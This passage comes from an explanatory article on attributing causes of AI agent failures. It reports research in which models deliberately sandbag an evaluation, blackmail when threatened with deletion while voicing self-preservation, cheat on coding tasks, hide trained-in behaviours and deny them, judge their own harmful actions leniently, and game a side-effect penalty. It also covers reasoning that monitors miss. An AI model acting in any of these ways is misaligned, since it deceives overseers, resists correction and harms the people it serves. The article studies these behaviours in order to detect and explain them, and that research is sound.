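Aditya and Gerson also tried their sandbagging edits on o3. The edits reduced the share of runs in which the model deliberately failed the arithmetic test from 31.6 percent to zero. They wrote that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the behaviour of both R1 and o3. A reader who had worked on an earlier, much larger set of sandbagging experiments with o3 disagreed, and the exchange that followed illustrates how hard it is to interpret a successful edit.

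The reader's main evidence came from earlier experiments that varied the consequence of a high score. In them, o3 sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or its abilities, but not when the consequence was unrelated. If o3 had sandbagged because it misread what the user wanted, it should have done so under the unrelated consequences too.

One of the post's authors replied that only a threat to deployment creates a contradiction, because the prompt begins with a statement that the user wants to see whether the model can be deployed. A model that tries to be helpful might infer that the user wants it to pass and therefore wants it to score low. The reader then produced results for prompts without that opening, with 200 runs per combination. Unrelated consequences still caused no significant sandbagging, but deployment and forgetting did under many of the prompts. The author accepted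 that this answered the objection and regretted the wording of the original conclusion, but remained confident about R1, which those experiments hadn't covered.

The author and the reader never agreed on what the original edits had shown. The reader thought they were no evidence at all, because some combination of changes can probably make any misbehaviour disappear, and an investigator who stopped there would have cleared o3 too soon. The author pointed out that the edits targeted only confusion and never told the model not to sandbag. The edits had also been developed on R1 and applied to o3 unchanged, so nobody had searched for changes that happened to work on o3.

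This does make a lucky result less likely, but it doesn't rule out a second cause. Just as the refund loss needed two wrong steps, o3 might sandbag only when a high score threatens its deployment *and* the document leaves room to think that the user wants a low one. Removing either the threat or the ambiguity would then stop the behaviour completely. The original edits and the reader's experiments would both produce the results they did, and confusion and deployment-seeking would both be causes.

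The reader raised the more troubling possibility that models often reason their way to believing that the user wanted whatever the models were already inclined to do. The motive would then be a partial cause of the confusion, which would in turn lead to the action. Clearing up the confusion could stop the action without removing the motive, just as blocking the refund call prevents the loss without changing the agent's decision to pay.

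## Evidence from written reasoning, internal activity, training and self-reports

Editing a prompt shows what an agent responds to, but not what happens between reading the prompt and acting. To investigate that, researchers can examine the model's written reasoning, internal activity, training data and answers to questions about its behavior. All four can mislead because something that regularly accompanies an action may not have caused it.

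*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested how Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, decides which job applicants to interview. When the model's reasoning included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99 percent of the time. But the sentence itself had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

### Resampling sentences

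A chain of thought is text, so an investigator can cut it off at any point and let the model write the rest again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use this to measure how much a single sentence matters. Suppose the support agent wrote "The shop has authorised this refund" halfway through its reasoning. The measurement has four steps:

1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and record what it does.
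2. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times from there.
3. Drop the continuations that begin with a sentence of much the same meaning.
4. Compare the outcomes of the two groups.

The importance of the sentence S is then

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

where A is the outcome with S in place, A′ is the outcome when the model writes another sentence T instead, and ≉ means that the two differ in meaning. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. If the agent refunds 80 percent of the time with the sentence and 60 percent without it, the importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10.

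An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues compared the two methods on ten hard maths problems, using a 14-billion-parameter version of R1. With forced answers, calculations seemed to matter most. With resampling, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or went back on an earlier step. Calculations tend to follow from a plan, much as the call to the refund tool follows from the decision to refund. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A model that has settled on four binary digits for each of the five 6s will arrive at 20 however it words the multiplication. (The right answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three.)

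### Self-preservation and blackmail

Some models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests wrote that self-preservation was critical. To test whether such sentences affect what a model does, Macar and colleagues ran a version of the blackmail scenario on four reasoning models with publicly available weights, including a version of R1. For each model, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

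Simple resampling has a weakness here, because the model often restates a removed sentence's idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again each time the idea came back. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds needed to eliminate its idea, and they measured importance only in chains where the idea was completely absent.

Sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003, a divergence that would correspond to a shift of 2 or 3 percentage points in the refund example. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat to expose his affair, were more important. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences mostly justify a decision that comes from elsewhere. They describe this as a null finding,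 not as proof that the models have no drive to preserve themselves.

That caution is right, because a motive can influence behavior even when the sentences expressing it are removed. The prompt stayed the same throughout, and it contained both the news of the deletion and an instruction much like the one that had made Claude Opus 4.1 blackmail far more often. If the prompt influences the plan directly, removing a remark about survival changes little, just as withdrawing one of two simultaneous refund requests doesn't prevent the loss. So the experiment is evidence against the stated reason as a cause, but much weaker evidence against the motive.

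The result also depends on how investigators replace a sentence. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern, which had little effect. When they instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail altogether. The model's next few words showed no reaction to a handwritten sentence in 24.5 percent of cases, compared with 11.4 percent for a resampled one. So an investigator who types "This might be a trick" into the support agent's reasoning and sees no change can't conclude that doubt is irrelevant. But a resampled sentence may bring in other ideas along with the doubt, so the doubt may not be the only cause of a change in behavior.

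### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers often test this with hints. Macar and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to a small version of R1, adding as a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they selected a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

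They then moved the first sentence of each chain to a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times, repeating this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the chain, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall. It had also made the model less likely to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often.

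A chain of thought can cause the answer without being faithful. The hint influenced the answer through the written steps, even though none of them mentioned it. A monitor that searches for a single false statement may find nothing, because each step looks reasonable.

The hiring test supports the same conclusion. An applicant's ethnicity or gender almost never appears in a model's reasoning. But when Macar and colleagues compared names typical of Black women and white men on identical résumés, the sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect. This figure is weaker evidence than the resampling results because it comes from a regression that was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

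These methods need written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening as models do more of their reasoning out of sight.

### Changing a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Later layers build on these activations. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record them, but testing whether a pattern in them causes an agent to issue improper refunds requires changing that pattern.

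Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another. For the refund, it would work like this:

1. Run the model on a clean message and record its activations.
2. Run it on a tampered message that is otherwise the same, and note the probability of a refund.
3. Run the tampered message again, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the activations with those from the clean run.
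4. See whether the probability of a refund falls.

If it does, that location carried information that affected the outcome. In the notation of structural causal models, step 3 is a do-operation on a variable inside the agent. Copying in the other direction, from the tampered run into the clean one, tests whether the information at that location is enough to produce a refund. The two tests can give different results if the model stores the same information in two places. Replacing one copy with its clean version then doesn't change the outcome, although inserting either copy into a clean run would be enough to trigger the refund.

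Bogdan and colleagues checked their resampling results by blocking the model from attending to one sentence and measuring how its predictions changed in each later sentence. The results correlated positively with resampling in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention captures only a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

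Steering adds a vector to a model's activations instead of copying in activations from elsewhere. Researchers collect texts that express a concept and texts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first to get a vector v that points towards the concept. While the model writes, they replace its activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A negative α steers the model away from the concept.

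Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and computed a vector for each word. They then offered the model pairs of activities and asked which it preferred. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the more the model tended to prefer it (a correlation of 0.71). For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

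To test whether the vectors influenced the choices, the researchers steered the model while it read half of the 64 activities and used the other half as a control. Steering with "blissful" raised the activities' average score by 212 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual version of that scale, an activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would now be chosen about 77 percent of the time in the first case and 15 percent in the second. Across 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with the model's preferences predicted the effect of steering well. In this case, the vectors helped cause the preferences they correlated with.

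The same team also studied blackmail in an early, unreleased version of the model, which blackmailed in 22 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's article of the same title (2026). The "desperate" vector became more active as the model decided on blackmail. Steering with this vector raised the blackmail rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Moderate steering with the "angry" vector also increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the executive's affair and so lost its leverage.

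Steering the model with "desperate" made it cheat more on programming tasks with impossible requirements, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. So a state inside the network can drive an action without leaving any sign in the text. This helps explain how Macar and colleagues could find so little effect from sentences about self-preservation, although they studied other models.

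The experiment shows that desperation, as represented by this vector, can cause blackmail. Measuring how much of the original 22 percent it caused would require removing the desperation activity that arose naturally. Adding calm comes close to this but may have effects of its own. The vector's name is also a simplification. It may represent time pressure as much as a fear of deletion, since the words it promotes most include "urgent" and "bankrupt", and it spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left.

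### Which tools find a hidden behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for *AuditBench* to find out which methods can detect hidden behaviours in a model. They trained each one, a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the copies not to confess.

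The investigator was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was investigating and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the right behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continue a raw text, with help from a second model | 58.0% |
| Write the user's next message, with help from a second model | 53.2% |
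| Continue a reply the investigator has begun, with help from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't look inside the model. They use a second model to write many varied prompts, and without it they were no better than plain chat. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the raw-text tool, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its runs.

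Tools that examine or change internal activity helped only with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and been trained less strongly against confessing. They raised the average success rate for this group from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. One such tool breaks activations down into recognisable topics. In a model that had learned to criticise AI regulation, it showed topics like government oversight, and the investigator found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. But with either of two prompting tools, the investigator found it in 15. With the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

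Steering the models towards honesty hurt the investigation because it often made them admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false leads.

AuditBench scores an investigator on naming the behaviour, and prompting may well be the best way to do that. It doesn't test finding out what drives a behaviour once somebody has noticed it, so its results don't show that internal tools are useless for attribution. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops by itself, so the success rates could be optimistic.

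### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

The AuditBench researchers planted each behaviour themselves, so they know where it came from. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) started with an unintended behaviour and looked for its source. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies when the request ends with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. On prompts like this, 7.63 percent of its responses were harmful.

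An earlier version of the model almost never complied, so the cause had to lie in the training that came between the two versions. That stage used 378,341 pairs of responses, each consisting of an accepted response, which the training makes more likely, and a rejected one, which it makes less likely. Xiao and Aranguri looked for the responsible pairs in four steps:

1. Take 150 prompts that trigger the behaviour. Feed the earlier version a harmful response and a harmless one to each prompt, and subtract the average activations for the second from those for the first. The average over all the prompts is a vector that represents the behaviour.
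2. Do the same for every training pair, subtracting the rejected response from the accepted one. This gives the direction in which the pair pushes the model.
3. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity with the behaviour's vector, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.
4. Remove the highest-ranked pairs, or swap their accepted and rejected responses, and train the earlier version again.

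The first three steps show only a resemblance, while the retraining tests whether the pairs were a cause. Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 pairs, about 8 percent of the total.

| Change | Harmful responses, highest-ranked pairs | Harmful responses, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs removed | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Responses swapped | 1.66% | 4.96% |

In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused. An automated grader had chosen the accepted responses, so the behaviour came from the grader's mistakes.

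Swapping reduced the rate by about two thirds compared with swapping random pairs, which itself lowered the rate to 4.96 percent. Xiao and Aranguri report a 78 percent reduction because they compare with the original rate. Retraining also adds some noise, since the rate after random removals ranged from 6.67 to 8.18 percent depending on how many pairs they removed. The rate after removing the highest-ranked pairs is well outside that range.

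Tian and Pearl's bounds imply that if the original model gave a harmful response to one of these prompts, the probability that it would not have done so without the 30,000 pairs is at least 63 percent. This applies to the pairs as a group, and possibly no single pair made a difference. The ranking was worse at finding a small number of bad examples than a judge model that rated responses for toxicity. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, using the judge model brought the rate of harmful responses down to 3.48 percent, compared with 5.13 percent using the ranking.

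The study covers one behaviour in one family of models, because the method requires the training data and the earlier version of the model, and few developers release both. A shop that rents its support agent from an AI company couldn't trace an improper refund this way, but the company could. Even then, the training data would explain why the agent tends to give such refunds, but not why it gave this one and refused others.

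### Asking the model

Asking the agent about its action is the easiest method. The answers can depend on the question, as Kimi K2.5's stated motives did. They also depend on whether the agent is judging something it has just done.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models by presenting the same action in different places. In the neutral version, a user shows the model the action in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In another, the action appears as the model's own previous message, and the user asks for a rating in the next message. In a third, the model acts and rates the action within a single response.

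One test used fixes for software bugs, where running the code shows whether a fix works. In the neutral version, the model rated a working fix higher than a broken one in 99 percent of comparisons. This fell to 92 percent when it rated its own previous message and 89 percent when it rated a fix in the same response that contained it. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for broken fixes, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

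The effect was larger in some of the safety tests. The researchers planted comments in code that led models to write insecure changes. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a change when it appeared as the model's own work. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

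Because the action stays the same, the difference in ratings must come from how the model encounters it. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. Presenting another model's fix as the model's own previous message didn't reduce accuracy in the bug-fixing test either. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself and then saw it presented as its own message. Letting the model reason more didn't reliably remove the bias, and its cause is still unknown.

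A developer who tests a reviewing model only on other models' work may therefore overestimate how well it will review its own. At least for the short tasks that Khullar and colleagues studied, a simple remedy is to ask for the review in a new conversation. The shop should do this when it shows the refund to the checking agent, and also if it wants the first agent's opinion.

Models seem better at describing their general tendencies. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. The researchers then trained the models again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses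 were and asked the models to rate themselves without showing them examples of their behaviour.

The models' average rating of their own misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04 at the start, rose to 0.53 after the bad training and fell to 0.19 after the corrective training. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of changes in their own behaviour. But the training could have changed their behaviour and their self-ratings separately. A model that has learned to give bad answers in general may also give a bad answer when asked whether it is good or evil, without drawing on any knowledge of how it behaves. Results from the smaller models support this doubt, because their self-ratings fell after the corrective training while much of their harmful behaviour remained.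 The smallest model trained on code was slightly more harmful after the correction than before.

AuditBench shows that training can easily change what a model admits without removing the behaviour. Many of its models readily confessed their hidden behaviour at first. After being trained not to confess, they rarely did so but still had the behaviour. An admission is therefore a good reason to investigate further, though steering can produce false ones. A denial from a model with unknown training is very weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

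## Separating the agent's contribution from external causes

An agent can reason well and still lose money because an external system failed. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that handles stuck payments. The agent asks the payment processor about a customer's payment and is told that the payment is still pending. It waits, asks again, sees no change and closes the case. The payment had gone through four minutes earlier, but the message reporting this was lost. The customer has paid but never receives the goods, and the merchant loses the value of the order plus a dispute fee.

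Causal Agent Replay and similar methods change one of the agent's steps at a time and rerun what follows. Here they would show that the loss disappears if the agent ships the goods, but the agent had no evidence that the money had arrived. These methods can't identify the missing message as a cause because the causal model has no variable for it. An investigator who can vary only the agent's steps will blame one of them, even with more data.

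### Splitting the loss three ways

Sharma therefore makes every message a variable too. In the test simulation, a payment processor, a ledger, the merchant's planning software and a bank feed each receive a separate stream of messages about an order. The simulator can delay, duplicate, reorder or drop these messages. An episode's outcome depends only on the case, the random seed, the agent's policy and the schedule of messages. If restoring one message and rerunning the same policy changes the loss, that message caused the change.

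Let L(π, w) be the loss of the agent's policy π in the world w as it was. Let w₀ be the same world with every message restored, and π* the best policy that uses no hidden information. Subtracting and adding L(π, w₀), and then doing the same with L(π*, w₀), gives

L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)] + [L(π, w₀) − L(π*, w₀)] + L(π*, w₀)

The first bracket is the infrastructure effect, the second is the gap between the agent and the best feasible policy, and the last term is a remainder. Suppose the agent loses 100, would have lost 30 with all messages restored, and the best feasible policy would have lost 10. The infrastructure effect is then 70, the policy gap 20 and the remainder 10. The remainder arises because Sharma measures losses against an ideal agent that knows in advance when each payment will resolve. Some payments resolve only after the shipping deadline, and no real policy can foresee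 their results.

The first two parts can be negative, so the three parts shouldn't be read as percentages of blame. An agent that ships at the first sign of payment can benefit from a missing message, because the message would have led it to ship an order that nobody ends up paying for. If the agent loses 20 with the faults and 30 without them, the infrastructure effect is −10. One of Sharma's policies worked like this, and its infrastructure effect over all cases was −6.8 percent of its loss. The policy gap is negative when the agent beats the reference policy on a case, which happened in 6.9 percent of episodes.

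The parts always add up to the loss, but the sizes of the first two depend on which change comes first. Sharma restores the messages and then swaps the policy. Suppose the best policy would lose only 40 with the messages still missing, perhaps because it also checks with the bank. If we swap the policy first, the loss falls from 100 to 40, so the policy accounts for 60. Restoring the messages then reduces the loss from 40 to 10, so the infrastructure accounts for 30. Changing the order therefore moves 40 from the infrastructure to the policy. The merchant lost that 40 only because the messages went missing *and* the agent relied on them, but Sharma's order attributes all of it to the infrastructure.

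In Sharma's results, a rule-based policy lost $213.63 per episode on average, and the split assigns 75.1 percent of that to infrastructure and 10.2 percent to the policy. But the best policy lost only $31.37, and on average the faults added nothing to its losses. Switching to it would have removed 85 percent of the rule-based policy's loss with every fault still in place. Both descriptions are accurate. Which one belongs in an incident report depends on whether the agent was supposed to cope with missing messages, and the equation can't determine that.

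### Planted causes

To compare attribution methods, Sharma needed episodes with a known cause. The experiment started from cases that a policy handled without loss, added faults and checked that a loss appeared. A further group of episodes had no harmful faults, and the policy lost money anyway. This gave 545 episodes across three policies:

- In 169, a single fault caused the loss.
- In 126, two faults caused it together and neither did so alone.
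- In 70, either of two faults was enough (overdetermination).
- In 180, the agent was the cause.

Every episode also contained harmless faults as distractors. An earlier version had none, and simply naming the earliest faulty message scored 100 percent.

| Percentage of causes correctly named | One fault | Both faults needed | Either fault enough | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the last irreversible action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
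| Blame the earliest late or missing message | 7 | 13 | 53 | 0 |
| Vary only the agent's steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Restore one message at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rank steps and messages together by individual effect | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Find the smallest set of messages whose repair removes the loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three-way split, then Shapley values for the messages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

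Varying only the agent's steps did no better than always blaming the last irreversible action. The zeros in that row follow from the method's design and could have been predicted without the experiment. The experiment showed how large the resulting error was in this simulation, where the method attributed to the agent $114,383.40 of losses that the faults had caused.

The perfect scores at the bottom are less impressive than they look. Sharma planted a cause by adding faults and checking that a loss appeared, and the successful methods remove faults and check that the loss disappears. Sharma accepts that any method able to repair messages will, by construction, correctly distinguish agent causes from infrastructure causes. The methods differ in how well they identify the right message, which is a harder task.

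In 27.8 percent of the 320 episodes with an infrastructure loss, the effects of restoring each message separately did not add up to the total. In one of them, a $24.99 order led to a loss of $28. The processor never received the message about the payment, and the bank feed delivered its messages in the wrong order. The loss required both faults, so repairing either one saves $28, and the two savings add up to $56. The Shapley value assigns $14 to each fault. Varying only the agent's steps attributes the whole $28 to its failure to ship the goods at the first step. In 5.6 percent of the 320 episodes, no single repair saved anything, although repairing everything did.

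A merchant who only wants to stop the losses doesn't need Shapley values. Finding the smallest set of messages to repair took an average of 2.3 reruns per episode, compared with 280.1 for computing the Shapley values. Repairing that set removed all of the infrastructure loss, while repairing only the message that ranked highest when messages were tested individually removed 82.4 percent of it.

### Language models add chance

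The main limit of these results is that the policies were deterministic programs rather than language models. A language model may succeed on a rerun because it chose differently, so one successful rerun with a message restored proves very little. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems. A model's score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Scores still varied considerably at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable token.

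Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo to separate the effect of an agent's action from chance. They restore a failed run to the state before a given step, insert a corrected action and let the same agent continue five times. They then repeat the process with the agent's original action, which serves as the placebo, and subtract the placebo success rate from the corrected one. If 80 percent of the corrected runs succeed and 20 percent of the placebo runs do, the correction raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. The same method would also work for a missing message, by comparing reruns in which it arrives with reruns in which it doesn't. Canale and Soulis kept only failures whose placebo runs succeeded at most 20 percent of the time, which makes the measurements clearer but excludes the failures most due to bad luck.

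*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses a simpler baseline, a clean run on the same input. It injects faults into an agent's tools and messages while keeping the model and the task the same, and pairs each faulty run with a clean one. If the agent's choices are partly random, a single clean run is only one sample of what could have happened without the fault.

Even an obvious fault may have made no difference to the outcome. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and varied only the computing resources. When strict limits on those resources were removed, the share of tasks affected by infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent to 0.5 percent, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. These figures alone don't show that the errors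 caused nearly all of the extra failures under strict limits, because some of the affected tasks might have failed anyway.

The error log doesn't show how many failures the resource limits caused, because it includes many crashes that weren't but-for causes of failure and omits some failures that the limits did cause. When the engineers raised the limits to three times the specification, errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet success rose by almost 4 points because the extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before.

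On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science software. If the memory limit is tight, the machine runs out before they have written any of the solution. Other models do the mathematics with the standard library, which needs much less memory. The failure depends on both the memory limit and the model's habit, like the 40 in the worked example that could be attributed to either side. *Aegis* (2025) reports that improving agents' environments substantially raised their success rates across a variety of models and tasks, but a different agent might also have avoided some of the failures that these improvements prevented.

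### The choice of baseline

The policy gap compares the agent with the best feasible policy. Other baselines can give very different results. Suppose a supplier has overcharged a shop by $100, and an agent has until midnight to dispute the invoice. If nobody disputes it, the shop loses $100. The agent usually gets $80 back, and the best available argument would get $90 back. This time the agent gets $60 back, so the shop loses $40.

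| Baseline | Loss under the baseline | What the agent added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | $100 | −$60 |
| The agent's usual action | $20 | +$20 |
| The best available action | $10 | +$30 |

The agent saved the shop $60 compared with doing nothing, but cost it $20 compared with the agent's usual behaviour and $30 compared with the best available action. All three figures are correct. The shop should use the first to decide whether to use the agent at all, the second to find out what went wrong on this occasion, and the third to see how much there is to gain from improving the agent.

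An agent's usual action is a bad baseline for measuring its habitual mistakes. If an agent refunds every customer who writes in capital letters, sampling its policy again produces the same refund, so its measured cost to the shop is zero. For a deterministic program, this measure is always zero because the program is compared with itself. Sharma therefore compares each step with the best of seven fixed alternatives.

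Comparing the agent's action with the best available action has a different weakness, because it relies on hindsight. In the $28 case, shipping at once would have been best, but only someone who already knew about the payment could have been sure of that. A fairer comparison is with policies that use only the information the agent had, such as π* in the three-way split.

Li and colleagues show how the choice of baseline changes the credit for each step of a run. An agent in a small grid world must collect a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the baseline is an agent that moves at random, nearly every step gets a similar share of the credit, because all of them had to be right. When the baseline is an agent that always heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps beyond the door get almost no credit, because that agent would have made them anyway.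 The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong.

### Charging the agent with other people's actions

Doing nothing seems the most neutral baseline, but it is surprisingly hard to get right. Researchers found this out when they tried to train agents to avoid side effects, meaning needless damage done in the course of a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

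reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. One choice for d is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal and has no reason to touch the dish. But once the customer has eaten, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent incurs a penalty for the meal. With two of the three measures of d, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. Similarly, an investigator who compares a shop's database before and after an agent's run will attribute to the agent changes that customers and other agents made.

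*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a test for whether an agent has an incentive to interfere. The test removes the task reward and keeps only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. The agent has this incentive if any policy then earns more reward than the default course of action.

A better baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for the meal. But this baseline fails when the task is to prevent something. In another test, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline world, an intact vase counts as a departure from it. The agent learned to take the vase off, collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

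Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems with a stepwise baseline, which compares the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. To include delayed effects, they also compare how the two states would develop if the agent took no further action. With suitable measures of d, agents trained this way left the dish alone and kept the vase safe.

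Sometimes an agent should undo what it has done. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. The agent therefore has no reason to close the door. Even if it did close the door in time to save the vase, an investigator using this baseline would hold it responsible for breaking the vase.

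Doing nothing can also be disastrous. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing at any moment, the car will crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it gets no penalty under the stepwise baseline, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sensible default, such as following the road, but say this is hard to define without a particular task in mind. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field still needed a new baseline. An investigator has an easier job than someone designing a general penalty, because the agent's task is known and its operator can say what should happen when the agent does nothing.

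### Skill and luck

In the supplier case, the agent's result was $20 worse than usual, but the agent may have argued as well as ever and met a stubborn clerk. This problem arises constantly in reinforcement learning, because a reward at the end of a run doesn't show which actions led to it.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football with strangers. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Standard training would make everything Alice did more likely in future. It subtracts the expected result from the actual one, but the expected result doesn't account for Megan's skill, because Alice didn't know about it beforehand. If a win counts as 1, a defeat as −1 and both seemed equally likely, the expected result is 0 and Alice's play gets a credit of 1.

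The remedy is to use what became known later. The credit for an action becomes

G − V(X, Φ)

where G is the result, X is what the agent knew when it acted, Φ is information from hindsight, and V is the result to expect given both. With Megan's skill in Φ, the expected result is close to 1 and Alice's credit is close to 0.

Given X, Φ must carry no information about the action. If Φ recorded that Alice had missed an open goal, the expected result would already account for the miss, and her mistake would look like bad luck. Mesnard and colleagues enforce this condition by training a second network to predict the action from Φ, while training Φ so that it can't. When they relaxed the condition, the agent's performance fell sharply.

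In the main test, an agent can pick up a key early on and use it much later to open a door for a reward of 1. In between, it collects ten apples, which are worth 1 or 10 each, depending on chance. The apples make the total reward so variable that a standard method needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80 percent of the time. The new method reached that rate much faster.

The condition on Φ is also useful in investigations. A missing message counts as bad luck only if the agent had no part in losing it. If the message was lost because the agent had flooded the processor with requests, an investigator can't subtract the loss from the agent's share.

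Later work made the separation exact. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the environment as a second player, called nature, and split the result of a run into three parts. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, the split is

G = V(s₀) + Σ A + Σ B

where V(s₀) is the average result from the starting state. Each A is the change in the expected result when the agent picks a particular action instead of leaving the choice to its usual policy, and each B is the change due to nature's response. As in Sharma's split, the intermediate terms cancel. Suppose the agent's choice of argument against the supplier raised the expected loss from $20 to $30, and the clerk's decision then raised it to $40. Of the extra $20, half was the agent's doing and half was bad luck.

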